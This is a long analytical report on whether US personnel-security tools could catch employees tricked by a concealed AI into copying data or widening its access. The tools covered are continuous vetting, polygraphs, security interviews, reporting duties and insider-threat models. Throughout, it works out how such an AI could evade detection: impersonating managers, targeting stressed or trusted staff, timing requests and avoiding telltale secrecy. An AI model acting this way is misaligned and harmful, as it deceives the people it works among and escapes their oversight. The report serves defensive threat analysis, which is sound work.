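In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, continuous vetting covered 78% of the government's vetted workforce, up from 74% the quarter before. The government enrolled people with the most sensitive access first, and Performance Accountability Council figures show the whole national security population already enrolled at an intermediate stage of the system. The full version is due in fiscal 2028. Most of the remaining gap is among staff in public trust positions outside national security, 54% of whom were enrolled, and low-risk staff, whose enrollment hasn't begun. The council plans to cover everybody by September 2028.

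The council nevertheless rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because delays in improving continuous vetting limit what the system can do. During that quarter, the number of alert cases waiting for an investigator to resolve rose from 9,000 to 27,000.

Federal clearance statistics can be inconsistent or inaccurate. The main report for the quarter shows a backlog of 121,000 investigations at DCSA, while its statistical companion shows over 152,000, perhaps because the two count different cases. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) had already criticized ODNI's data. According to the council's summary, GAO found that 86% of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate and that other measures had similar problems. The enrollment and alert figures above may be sound, but differences of a few percentage points are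 too small to rely on.

Agencies also have to sort serious alerts from trivial ones. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. The department classed 92% as low-risk and 2% as high-risk. DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people whose records trigger alerts. Even if copying the dataset did create an alert, an official might not review it until two weeks after the data was taken.

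### What an alert rate of 1.13 per 100 implies

Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, according to the council's report for the first quarter of fiscal 2026. The council counts an alert as actionable if it contains information that neither the employee nor anyone else had already reported. Jones points out that such an alert is only a reason for review, not a finding against anyone.

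The council doesn't explain how it arrived at this rate, but it can be roughly checked. Jamison reports that about 948,000 contractor employees make up roughly one in four of those enrolled, which implies a total of about 3.8 million people. At 1.13 alerts per 100 people, they would generate about 43,000 alerts a quarter. Jones measured the bars on one of the council's charts and got roughly 50,000 for the same quarter, so the figures are at least compatible.

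Jones used the same method to get a figure near 125,000 for the previous quarter. Enrollment barely changed between the two quarters, so the rate must have more than halved, and the council has not explained why. The figure of 1.13 is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also combines cleared staff with public trust employees. The system has checked fewer sources on public trust employees, so the rate for cleared staff alone could be higher.

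The argument about deceived employees doesn't depend on the exact rate. Take the employer from the earlier example, with 1,000 staff of whom ten act on deceptive instructions in a given year. At 1.13 alerts per 100 people per quarter, the whole workforce generates

1,000 × 0.0113 × 4 ≈ 45 alerts a year

If the ten deceived employees have the same kinds of debts, arrests and travel as everyone else, they generate

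10 × 0.0113 × 4 ≈ 0.45 alerts a year

About one alert in a hundred concerns a deceived employee, the same as deceived employees' share of the workforce, so an alert doesn't change the probability that an employee has been deceived (the likelihood ratio is 1).

The chance of an alert is even smaller if the administrator receives the message in the morning and makes the copy that afternoon. The chance that her records happen to produce one that day is about 0.0113 / 91, or 1 in 8,000. The alert would concern something like a late mortgage payment, and the official reviewing it would have no reason to ask her about a file transfer.

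The true ratio might not be exactly 1. An employee going through a divorce or a debt crisis may generate alerts and also be too distracted to check a request carefully, which would raise the ratio a little. But an AI that can read personnel information might prefer to approach employees with spotless records, because their colleagues trust them, and this would lower it. Both effects are guesses. Even if the first is real, alerts would be a weak signal of a person's state of mind and would mostly flag employees with personal or financial trouble.

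The more advanced version of continuous vetting will search more sources, which should reveal more undisclosed arrests and debts. It would help detect deceived employees only if one of the new sources recorded what people do at their desks, which is the role of user activity monitoring.

### Could vetting select people who resist deception?

A defender of vetting could accept all of this and reasonably reply that the government chooses which questions to ask. If some people are much harder to fool than others, investigators could test for that quality and agencies could hire accordingly. They could do this without detecting a particular deception, just as an airline can test its pilots without predicting a particular emergency.

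Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity*, review methods, models and questionnaires published between 2017 and 2025 for measuring who is vulnerable. Their review covers both people who do harm by mistake and people who intend it. They find that the field is fragmented and that researchers often treat vulnerability as a fixed trait when it can change with circumstances.

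Papatsaroucha and colleagues divide human vulnerability into four domains. Psychological factors, such as personality and attitudes, are relatively stable. Cognitive factors include biases, awareness of threats and willingness to trust. Behavioral factors are habits, such as ignoring a security policy or disclosing too much online. The fourth domain, a person's state at the time, can change from day to day and includes alertness, time pressure, multitasking and interruptions.

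A test given before hiring would be most useful if stable factors largely determined who gets deceived. The evidence on personality is not encouraging, because the link between agreeableness and susceptibility is uncertain, and agreeable people also have qualities that employers want. Papatsaroucha and colleagues note that people who have been through a cyber incident may become either very cautious or overconfident about their ability to spot the next one. An adjudicator who learned that an applicant had once fallen for a phishing email would therefore not know whether to count it for or against them.

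Some invented numbers show how much state could matter. Suppose that an employee has a 1% chance of obeying a false request on an ordinary day and a 10% chance on a rushed one, and that one day in five is rushed. Her average risk is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Rushed days account for 2 of those 2.8 percentage points, or about 70% of the risk. The agency would learn little about those days from a test on a calm morning before she was hired. But an AI assistant that can read her calendar can wait for a rushed day, so the relevant risk is 10% rather than 2.8%.

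Even so, a moderately good test could be useful. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, ten of whom would obey a false request, and that a test flags six of those ten and 30% of the rest, for a likelihood ratio of 2. If the agency rejects everyone flagged, it turns away 303 people, 297 of whom would not have obeyed. Of the 697 who remain, four would obey, or about 0.57%, compared with 1% of all applicants. The test cuts the risk per employee by over 40%, but the agency has to reject nearly a third of applicants.

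The benefit shrinks against an AI that can approach many people. If each employee's risk is 0.57% instead of 1%, the chance of success in 100 attempts falls from the earlier example's 63% to about 44%. The agency could hardly rely on that improvement.

The benefit of selection shrinks further if the deception would fool nearly everybody. In Hofling's experiment, about 95% of the nurses complied. If the same test were given to 100 people, 95 of whom would comply, it would pass 38 of those 95 and three or four of the other five. About 92% of the people hired would still comply. Selection works best when few people are susceptible, but most people may be susceptible to a skilled impersonation of a manager making a routine request.

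Such a test would also be hard to validate. Researchers would have to compare applicants' scores with what happened to them later, but the CERT Insider Threat Team found that most unintentional cases go unreported. Simulated phishing gives quicker results, but clicking a link in a strange email may be a poor predictor of whether someone would question an ordinary request from her manager. An agency that selected on click rates could end up with staff who are good at spotting bad emails but no better at recognizing other kinds of deception.

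Even a test that works would have another drawback, because agencies want administrators who do what their managers reasonably ask without demanding proof each time. Screening out everybody inclined to cooperate would probably reduce the number of deceived employees, but it would also slow down a great deal of legitimate work. It seems more sensible to have a cooperative administrator and require her to phone before certain transfers, provided that her office follows the rule.

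### Staff at AI developers

Directive 4 covers people, including contractors, who need access to classified information or hold sensitive government positions. An engineer at an AI company is covered only if her job meets one of those conditions. Otherwise the company decides how to vet her. But the theft of model weights, which most worries Dassanayake and colleagues, needn't involve anyone with a clearance.

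A company could run its own version of the government's system, checking criminal and credit records before hiring and at intervals afterwards. These checks would be a reasonable precaution against employees bribed by a competitor or a foreign state. They would not identify the researchers in Dassanayake and colleagues' example, who widen a model's access one sensible-looking step at a time, because they have no more debts or arrests than colleagues who refuse the model's requests.

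Testing recruits for susceptibility is also less useful at such a company because the job itself may make them more susceptible. Papatsaroucha and colleagues include in their cognitive domain weaknesses that arise from working with AI, such as over-reliance on its output and a tendency to verify less of it. A recruit may have few of these habits when she takes the test. She then works with a capable AI assistant all day, and each time it is right she has a little less reason to check it.

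## Polygraphs, security interviews and the duty to report

Vetting officials rely mostly on records, and the false request does not appear in any of the records they search. The administrator may remember it, though, so an official could learn about it by asking her. Some agencies use a polygraph when they question staff, and all cleared staff must report certain things without being asked.

### How a screening polygraph works

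The polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while the person answers yes-or-no questions. In a criminal case the examiner can ask about a specific event, but screening has no such event, so the questions have to be general. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review prompted by a dispute over screening at the US Department of Energy, gives typical examples, such as whether the person has committed sabotage or espionage, has had unauthorized foreign contact, or has "disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person".

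Before attaching the sensors, the examiner explains the instrument and goes through every question so that none comes as a surprise. Each recording takes four to seven minutes. The examiner then evaluates the charts and asks about any strong reaction. At the Department of Energy, a session without complications took about two and a half hours.

Practitioners believe that a lie causes fear of detection, or some other arousal, and that the polygraph records its physical signs. But a nervous person's heart may race at every question, so the examiner needs something to compare with. As the National Research Council explains, one common method is to mix in questions that make almost anybody uneasy, such as whether the person has ever stolen a small object from work. An honest employee should worry more about the theft question than about the questions on espionage, and a spy should do the opposite.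 If the reactions to the espionage questions are consistently stronger, the examiner infers that the person may be concealing something and investigates further.

The National Center for Credibility Assessment, the government's polygraph school, describes the scoring in a 2016 training handout, *Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES)*, a copy of which is posted on the critics' website AntiPolygraph.org. The examiner asks two security questions three times each, scores each reaction and adds up the scores, then repeats this with two other questions. Consistent reactions lead to another interview and then a narrower test.

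### Why the administrator could pass honestly

The examiner assumes that a guilty person knows she is guilty, but the administrator doesn't know this about herself. Her denials of espionage and sabotage are true, at least as most people understand those words. Her denial of unauthorized disclosure is false if the dataset was classified, because the server belongs to the AI or its operator. But she believes it, so she has no more reason to react to the question than a colleague who has disclosed nothing.

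According to the National Center for Credibility Assessment, credibility assessment tests the agreement "between an individual's memories and statements". The deceived administrator's memories and statements agree, so the examiner would correctly conclude that she isn't lying but would learn nothing about where the data went.

The National Research Council also noted that with such general questions, both the examiner and the employee may be unsure what counts as a truthful answer. The review committee found no agency with clear and stable criteria. Better definitions would help someone who wonders whether chatting with a former colleague was a disclosure, but not the administrator, who would apply any definition to the facts as she understands them.

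She might react more strongly if she had begun to have doubts, perhaps because nobody at the partner organization ever mentioned the data. She might also react if the AI had told her to keep the transfer secret, since she would then be withholding something from an examiner who had asked her to leave nothing out. In either case, the polygraph's likelihood ratio for deceived employees could rise above 1, though any estimate of how far would be a guess. A concealed AI can keep the ratio low by making a request that needs no secrecy.

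### The 2003 review and its 10,000 employees

The National Research Council committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. It concluded that among people with no training in beating the test, polygraphs distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower, because the questions are vaguer. Only one field study bore directly on the accuracy of screening job applicants, and the committee considered it flawed.

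The committee illustrated what this means for an employer by imagining 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought the evidence justified. The index is the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the National Research Council plotted 52 sets of laboratory results against curves with indexes of 0.81 and 0.91.

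An agency can set the threshold low, to catch most spies, or high, to spare loyal staff. The first two rows of the table are the committee's results, and the next two follow from them. The last row adds the assumption that 100 of the loyal employees, 1% of the workforce, have acted on a false request without realizing it was false.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
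| Other employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Spies as a share of everyone who fails | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio for spies | 5 | 51 |
| Deceived employees who fail, out of 100 | 16 | 0.4 |

With the low threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal people for every spy it flags. With the high threshold, the test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee called this "an unacceptable choice" and found the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

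All of these accuracy figures concern people who know they have something to hide. Deceived employees don't know, so they belong among the 9,990 others and should fail at the same rate. With the low threshold, 16 of the 1,606 people who fail are deceived, which is 1%, the same as their share of the workforce. Better technology would not help find them, because a perfect lie detector would flag all ten spies and none of the deceived employees.

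Later research has not strengthened the case for the polygraph. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) reviews research published since 2003, focusing on legal cases rather than screening. Proponents of the technique claim it is at least 90% accurate and cite the National Research Council in support. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reply that the proponents have misread the Council, that the quality of research has changed little, and that the Council's main conclusions still stand.

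Even so, the government was still training examiners in the Test for Espionage and Sabotage in 2016. The National Center for Credibility Assessment tells them to follow an unclear or failed test with further ones, each better at clearing innocent people. This may reduce the number of loyal employees under suspicion, but it cannot catch anyone who passed the first test, and most deceived employees would pass it.

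The National Research Council committee did think that polygraph screening could discourage wrongdoing and produce confessions, because people believe it works. The administrator isn't tempted to do wrong and has nothing to confess, so these effects mostly don't apply to her. The committee also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. If a security office trusts the administrator more because she has passed, it may look less closely at her transfers.

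A polygraph might help the administrator more after someone has discovered the loss, because investigators could then ask about a specific event, the use best supported by evidence. Department of Energy rules reproduced by the National Research Council provided for examinations to clear employees who asked for them. She could volunteer for one to support her claim that she thought her manager had sent the message. This would be risky, because the National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to when others believe they are guilty. The examiner may well believe she is guilty, since her account copied the data.

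### Asking for facts instead of a confession

An interviewer without a polygraph could ask the administrator, "Have you disclosed anything without authority?" She would wrongly say no, because the AI deceived her about whether the copy was authorized.

An interviewer could ask, "What unusual requests have you had, and who made them?" A deceived employee only has to describe what happened. She can say that her manager wanted a dataset copied to a partner's server, and she has no reason to lie about it. A spy would probably leave out the request that mattered, so this question works best on deceived employees, the people a polygraph is least able to identify.

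The interviewer can then call the manager, which gives the interview an important advantage over the polygraph. The National Research Council points out that doctors who screen for rare conditions with an imperfect test usually have a more accurate test for the people it flags, and that nothing similar exists for the polygraph. A suspicious request can be checked accurately because the manager knows whether he made it.

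The follow-up also keeps false alarms manageable. Suppose that 1,000 employees report a total of 500 unusual requests, nearly all genuine, and that checking each one takes a five-minute call. The security office could check them all in about 42 hours without accusing anyone.

Examiners already use some suitable techniques. The National Center for Credibility Assessment recommends a non-threatening interview before the polygraph test, with a visual map of key words to help people remember. It also tells examiners to ask for details that seem unimportant. However, these techniques are meant to "draw out something hidden" about espionage, compromised information, damage to systems or terrorism. The administrator isn't hiding anything, and she may not connect a routine copy with any of those subjects.

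Nobody seems to have published a test of how well either question would uncover deceived employees. The open-ended question can work only if the administrator remembers the request, found it unusual and feels free to discuss it.

Security interviews are infrequent, so employees can forget relevant events before anyone asks about them. The Department of Energy repeated polygraph examinations every five years for some positions, in addition to examinations at irregular intervals. A systems administrator might copy hundreds of datasets in five years, and a copy that took a few minutes and caused no trouble would be easy to forget.

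She is also unlikely to mention a request that seemed normal, so the interview, like honest reporting, will tend to miss the best deceptions.

Secrecy may be easier to impose on cleared staff than on other people. An accountant might become suspicious if a stranger told her not to discuss a payment with anyone, but a cleared administrator is used to restricted projects that she can't discuss with colleagues. If she is told that a deceptive request is part of such a project, she may withhold it from a security interviewer out of loyalty.

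These conditions multiply. Suppose that half of deceived employees remember the request, that 20% of those found it unusual, and that 70% of those feel free to talk about it. The interview would then uncover

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7%

of the deceived employees. If the interviewer asked about every recent outside transfer, the requests would no longer have to seem unusual, and the figure would rise to 35%. That is probably optimistic, since people remember routine work less well, and the interviews would take much longer. The percentages are invented, but they show how much of the interview's value could disappear with the word "unusual".

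An interview held months after the dataset was copied might reveal a deception that is still going on, but it can't bring the dataset back. Interviews have a better chance of stopping slow manipulation, such as Dassanayake and colleagues' example of researchers who widen an AI's access one step at a time. If an interviewer asked who had proposed each step, the researchers could truthfully answer that the AI had, and this might happen before they approved the last step.

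### What cleared staff must report

An employer that can't interview people constantly can require them to report information themselves. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (2017) lists what people with access to classified information or in other sensitive positions, including contractors, must report to their agencies.

Everyone covered must report private foreign travel, unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and close or continuing relationships with foreign nationals. They must also report certain worrying conduct by cleared colleagues. Other reporting requirements depend on the level of access. People with Secret access must report arrests, bankruptcy and contact with journalists seeking classified information, among other things. Those with Top Secret access must also report marriage, foreign bank accounts and windfalls of $10,000 or more.

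Most of these categories are irrelevant to the administrator's case. The rules on foreign contacts cover unofficial relationships, and each agency decides what staff must report about official contacts. A work message from an American manager doesn't look like either kind of foreign contact.

One reporting category does fit what happened. Staff at both levels must report any attempt to obtain classified information by elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement, "regardless of means". Elicitation means getting information from someone without revealing the real purpose. The attempt need not be foreign and can arrive by email. A report should include the date, the people involved, the method of contact, the electronic address and the information sought. These details are good starting points for tracing a concealed AI.

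But the administrator thinks the message is an ordinary request from her manager, so she doesn't recognize it as an attempt she should report. If staff had to report every request for classified information that appeared to come from a colleague, security offices would receive a large part of the agency's daily correspondence.

Contractors have a somewhat broader duty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*, a company must report efforts by "any individual, regardless of nationality" to gain unauthorized access to classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. An AI might not count as an individual, but a government security office would presumably want the report either way.

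ODNI's *SEAD 3 Toolkit* offers agencies an office poster warning that foreign intelligence services target employees by posing as legitimate contacts or colleagues. The poster might persuade an employee to check a message by phone, but it doesn't identify which messages are false.

### How often and how fast people report

There seems to be little public evidence on how often or how quickly cleared staff report suspicious requests. Under Directive 3, agencies must analyze the reports they receive, and the Security Executive Agent must monitor whether the requirements are effective, but nobody has to publish the numbers. Even a published count would be hard to interpret. An agency that received 50 reports of attempted elicitation in a year could not calculate a reporting rate without knowing how many attempts its staff had missed, or noticed but not reported.

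The CERT Insider Threat Team found that most unintentional cases go unreported, which suggests that the reporting rate is low. But the finding covers incidents in many kinds of organizations and doesn't separate people who noticed nothing from people who noticed and kept quiet. Employers can measure reporting directly with simulated phishing, because they know how many fake emails they sent, but the results may be as poor a guide to routine requests as click rates are.

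Speed matters most when an AI is approaching many people. Suppose that it contacts one employee an hour, that each has a 1% chance of complying, and that somebody has just reported it. If the security office takes 24 hours to warn everyone, the AI can try 24 more people, and the chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.99^24 ≈ 21%

If the warning goes out within an hour, the chance is about 1%. The delay includes the time the employee takes to report and the time the security office takes to act. Directive 3 calls for staff to report as soon as possible, but prompt reporting can't make up for an office that reads its reports once a week.

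### Whether punishment keeps people quiet

Fear of punishment can't deter an employee from reporting a deception she doesn't suspect. It may affect someone who becomes suspicious, and the effect should depend on when she does. The administrator risks little by reporting the message before she makes the copy, though she might annoy her manager if the message turns out to be real. Once she has made the copy, reporting the message also means admitting her own mistake, which she could be punished for.

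She has some reason to worry. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to keep track of cleared employees who break security rules and to apply a graduated scale of discipline for violations and negligence. When a company confirms that someone has lost or compromised classified information, its final report to the government names the person responsible and lists any earlier incidents. But staff can also lose their clearances under Directive 3 if they fail to make a required report, and an adjudicator reviewing the case can count prompt reporting in their favor.

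Her incentive to stay silent depends largely on her chance of getting caught. Suppose she expects a week's suspension if she reports the copy and dismissal if someone discovers that she hid it. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a purely selfish employee would stay quiet unless dismissal seemed at least 20 times as bad as the suspension. A well-disguised deception makes discovery less likely, so it makes silence more tempting.

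The administrator's loyalty should make her more willing to report than this calculation implies. But she may not be certain that the request was false, and the prospect of discipline gives her a reason to decide that it was probably fine. She can then drop the matter without thinking she is hiding anything.

The rules give cleared staff a motive to stay silent, but none of this proves that fear suppresses reporting. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar workplaces with different penalties, or following one workplace through a change of policy. The confidential database that the CERT Insider Threat Team asked for would help, because people could contribute to it with less risk. Until such evidence exists, an agency has good reason to impose only a small penalty for an honest mistake that is reported promptly, since the administrator may be the only person who can tell the agency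 about it.

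## Behavioral warning signs and the model of the disgruntled insider

If the administrator never reports the message, her colleagues may still notice something odd about her. Most of the spies and saboteurs researchers have studied worried the people around them before doing any damage. Insider-threat programs therefore ask managers and co-workers to report troubling behavior, and analysts often interpret the reports using a model of how an employee turns against an employer.

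### From troubled employee to hostile act

The model grew out of work by psychologists who studied spies and saboteurs. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* describes an early project for the Department of Defense, in which the former CIA psychiatrist Jerrold Post worked with Eric Shaw and Keven Ruby. They spent two years in the late 1990s on interviews, case studies and published research. The paper reports that they found a cluster of psychological characteristics that malicious insiders shared.

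In 2015, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set out four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order before a hostile act:

- **Predispositions**, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary
- **Stressors**, which can be personal, professional or financial
- **Concerning behaviors**, such as arguments, unexplained absences, security violations or unreported foreign travel
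- **A poor response by the organization**, which may ignore the problem or make it worse

Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010, is one of their examples. Manning had contacts among hackers before enlisting. The Army reprimanded her for a YouTube video showing the inside of a secure facility. It later took away her weapon after a violent episode but left her access to classified systems in place.

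Only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever harm their employers, and good management can stop someone from progressing toward a hostile act. But Shaw and Sellers insist that the path begins with those predispositions: "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." Hofling's nurses showed that such people do obey false instructions, so the administrator can do the damage without taking any of the earlier steps.

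Shaw and Sellers note that an insider preparing an attack may seek help from "witting or unwitting others". Here the concealed AI is the one preparing, and the administrator is one of the unwitting others. A program that applied the model to her would be examining the wrong party, and the AI has no personal problems, such as divorce or drinking, that anyone could report.

### The cases behind the model

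Shaw and Sellers drew on cases in which someone had already done harm. In a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol. In research on attacks against computer systems, 80% of the offenders had already drawn their organizations' attention through lateness, arguments, security violations or similar conduct. Another study found that 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before giving secrets to a foreign government.

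The last figure is less impressive than it looks. The negative events include poor performance reviews, problems with colleagues and a stressful work environment, which many loyal employees also experience. If 70% of ordinary staff had such an experience over a similar period, the likelihood ratio even for spies would be only

92% / 70% ≈ 1.3

The 70% is invented, but no one can tell how useful the sign is without a figure of that kind. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that everyone experiences stress and that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established". They also warn that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were.

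Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) at the Pentagon's personnel security research center later examined the evidence on predispositions in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. They reviewed the unclassified literature and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence that predispositions are related to the risk of an attack, but thought it premature to screen all defense applicants for them. Much of the research consists of individual case studies, and researchers often assess the offender's psychology after the attack. The report's preface calls the model descriptive rather than predictive.

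The Pentagon asked Baweja and colleagues to concentrate on intentional attacks, so their conclusions don't cover the administrator. They also report a link between low agreeableness and insider attacks. Being deceived is tentatively linked to high agreeableness, so using low agreeableness as a warning sign could make people like her look less risky.

The model now fits her case a little better. Shaw's 2024 paper, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, added immaturity to the model's predispositions and divided it into naivety and gullibility. His examples are Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, and Sharon Scranage, a CIA clerk in Ghana. Both became involved with people working for foreign intelligence services. They may have been gullible about these people's motives, but unlike the administrator, they knew they were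 giving secrets to outsiders. Shaw calls this and his other recent additions useful hypotheses.

Shaw and his colleagues have also turned the model into scoring tools. An analyst needs about two hours to score a new case with one of them and 20 minutes with a simpler version. Shaw reports that different analysts reach similar scores with the longer tool, which is useful, but analysts can agree and still be wrong about who is dangerous. Scoring 1,000 employees would take 2,000 hours with the longer tool, roughly a working year for one analyst, and about 333 hours with the shorter one. Programs are therefore likely to score people who have already attracted attention and to pass over the administrator, who has not.

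### How a program uses the signs

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how agencies can meet the 26 minimum standards. Seven standards cover the senior official in charge, five cover training for program staff, and three cover training for other employees. Another four cover access to information, four cover network monitoring, and three cover analysis and response. The standards don't require agencies to adopt Shaw and Sellers' model, but a program that meets them will collect much of the evidence needed to apply it.

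Some of that evidence comes from co-workers. Every agency must give cleared staff a secure electronic way to report concerns, along with a list of warning signs. The task force describes spy cases in which colleagues said only after the arrest that they had noticed something suspicious. Some hadn't thought it important, some didn't want to be known as a snitch, and others didn't know how to report it. Shaw and Sellers add that people may stay silent because they fear retribution, fear ruining a colleague's career, or believe management favors the person. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to stop insiders to human behavior, including late reports about co-workers and successful social engineering.

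Even willing colleagues would have little to report about the administrator. In a study of attacks on financial firms' information systems, other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. Co-workers were among them in 64% of those cases, or about 20% of all the attacks. The administrator has no plan to confide, and although she might mention the copy over lunch, her colleagues would think she was describing ordinary work.

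The program also collects records. The National Insider Threat Task Force suggests that human resources offices supply records such as performance evaluations, lateness complaints, disciplinary statements, payroll garnishments (wages withheld to pay a creditor) and equal opportunity complaints. It says these records help identify "unmet employee expectations", meaning people with a reason to be disappointed in their employer.

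Analysts in the hub combine these records with colleagues' reports and monitoring alerts. If an alert still worries them after they check it, they open an inquiry, and a serious case may go to investigators. By law, an agency must tell the FBI immediately about any sign that classified information may have reached a foreign power without authorization. Lesser matters can go to a security office, human resources or an employee assistance program.

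Combining personnel records with monitoring data should help analysts recognize a spy, because debts and a bitter dispute with a supervisor make an unusual file transfer look more suspicious. It may make the deceived administrator harder to find, because, as the task force points out, personnel information can also explain conduct that seems anomalous. If her transfer did trigger an alert, an analyst would learn that she is a systems administrator with good evaluations and no debts, and might reasonably close the matter.

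Suppose that monitoring software flags half of all deceptive transfers, and that analysts close 90% of alerts about people with clean files. The detection rate for deceived employees with clean files then falls from 50% to 5%. Analysts would also close 90% of the false alarms about similar colleagues, so the likelihood ratio would stay the same. An analyst who called the manager before closing the alert would avoid this drop in detection, whatever the administrator's file contained.

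### Her behavior, sign by sign

Grievance is the sign most associated with the model. Shaw defines disgruntlement as levels of anger, blame and victimization that differ significantly from those of a person's peers, and describes software that looks for them in employees' messages. He reports that these levels help separate employees who are merely unhappy from those who have shown other signs of insider risk. The deceived administrator would probably send her supposed manager a polite note that the copy is done. Other deceived employees may resent their employers, but presumably no more often than employees who haven't been deceived.

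For the same reason, she would show no hostility. She has no quarrel with her colleagues, and the false request gives her no cause to start one. She would have no unexplained wealth because the AI deceives her instead of paying her.

Curiosity about matters outside the job is a sign that someone is collecting secrets. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, broke into his supervisor's computer to get sensitive information. By contrast, the administrator opens a dataset she already handles. An AI trying to get several unrelated datasets might have to send her looking in unfamiliar places, which a colleague or a monitoring tool could notice. It can reduce that risk by choosing an employee whose job already covers the data.

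A deceived employee might happen to have debts, such as a large mortgage or a former husband's unpaid bills, that a program with access to credit data could detect. Analysts have good reason to look for financial stress, since it helped motivate spies such as Aldrich Ames. But the AI deceiving her isn't offering her money, and her debts don't make the false request any more believable.

Odd hours are harder to classify. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists after-hours use of special access rights as a possible computer-related violation. Systems administrators often work at night because maintenance disrupts fewer people then, so the sign may well appear by chance. A concealed AI might also ask for the copy at midnight because her manager will be asleep and unable to answer the phone, in which case the deception would have produced the warning sign.

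The deception could also produce secrecy, haste and a new contact. If the AI tells the administrator to keep the project quiet, a colleague may notice that she avoids a question about it. If the AI sets a tight deadline, she may skip a confirmation call she normally makes. If it invents a liaison officer at the partner organization, she will start exchanging messages with someone nobody in her office has met.

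These are the most promising behavioral signs because they come from the false request and not from her life outside work. Shaw and Sellers describe covert communications and other concealment as preparation for a hostile act, so an analyst might at first mistake her secrecy and unknown contact for signs of spying. But the mistake would at least lead somebody to ask her about the contact, and she would answer truthfully.

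A colleague still has to see the warning sign, find it strange and report it in time. That seems unlikely if the employee makes the copy within minutes of receiving the message. A slower deception gives colleagues more chances. If an AI spends six weeks persuading an engineer to widen its access, her teammates may notice that she has become evasive about a project they used to discuss freely.

The AI can also avoid producing these signs by making an unhurried, open request through a familiar channel. But without a deadline, the administrator has time to call her manager, and without an instruction to keep quiet, she may mention the request to him. Teaching staff to treat secrecy and urgency as warnings therefore helps employers even if a careful AI then stops using them.

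### The programs' reply

Officials could fairly object that their programs don't look only for disgruntled people. The official definition covers unwitting harm, and the DoD's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a short training aid, warns that an unwitting insider "can be just as harmful as the malicious one". ODNI describes programs that try to help employees early enough that they can keep their jobs in good standing. This approach suits a deceived employee much better than one designed only to catch and punish.

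Programs also train the people whom an adversary might deceive. Cleared staff must take awareness training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access to classified information, and every year after. One of the four required topics is how adversaries recruit insiders and collect classified information. Program analysts must have timely access to government intelligence about adversaries, and the National Insider Threat Task Force wants them to examine seemingly innocuous events with counterintelligence in mind. An analyst who does this might wonder who requested the administrator's transfer, even if nothing in her file looked wrong.

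These are strengths, but they mostly serve to educate employees. DoD tells senior leaders to detect "when insiders might be at malicious work", but gives no equivalent advice on detecting insiders who have been misled. The task force's guide lists no behavior that would distinguish a deceived employee from a colleague carrying out a genuine request. Its monitoring requirements might expose an unusual transfer, but they would do so whether or not the employee had been deceived.

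Education could still be worth more than any list of warning signs, because an employee who recognizes a false request can stop the scheme. But its actual effect is uncertain. The default awareness course takes about 30 minutes and also has to cover warning signs in colleagues and the rules for reporting them. Some programs judge their training by participants' feedback and the number of reports soon afterward. Reports could double because staff became quicker to mention a colleague's drinking, even if no one got better at questioning a manager's instructions.

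### When stress causes both

Like vetting alerts, behavioral signs might help catch deceived employees indirectly if stress makes people both easier to deceive and more likely to attract attention. Greitzer and colleagues reviewed research that links stress to unintentional harm. Stressed employees may also arrive late or argue with colleagues, and a monitoring program could record that behavior.

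The evidence doesn't show how strong this effect is, but some assumed numbers can set a rough limit. Take 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are under serious stress. In the first case, stress doubles the yearly risk of obeying a false request from 1% to 2%. On average, 4 stressed employees and 8 others are deceived. If the program flags 10% of stressed employees and 2% of the rest, then

detection rate = (4 × 10% + 8 × 2%) / 12 ≈ 4.7%

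The program flags 36 people in all, and its false-alarm rate is about 3.6%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. The table compares this result with a case where stress has a much stronger effect and a case where the program identifies every stressed employee perfectly.

| Risk of obeying a false request | Ratio if the program flags 10% of stressed staff and 2% of others | Ratio if it flags all stressed staff and nobody else |
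|---|---|---|
| 2% under stress, 1% otherwise | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% under stress, 1% otherwise | 2.2 | 3.9 |

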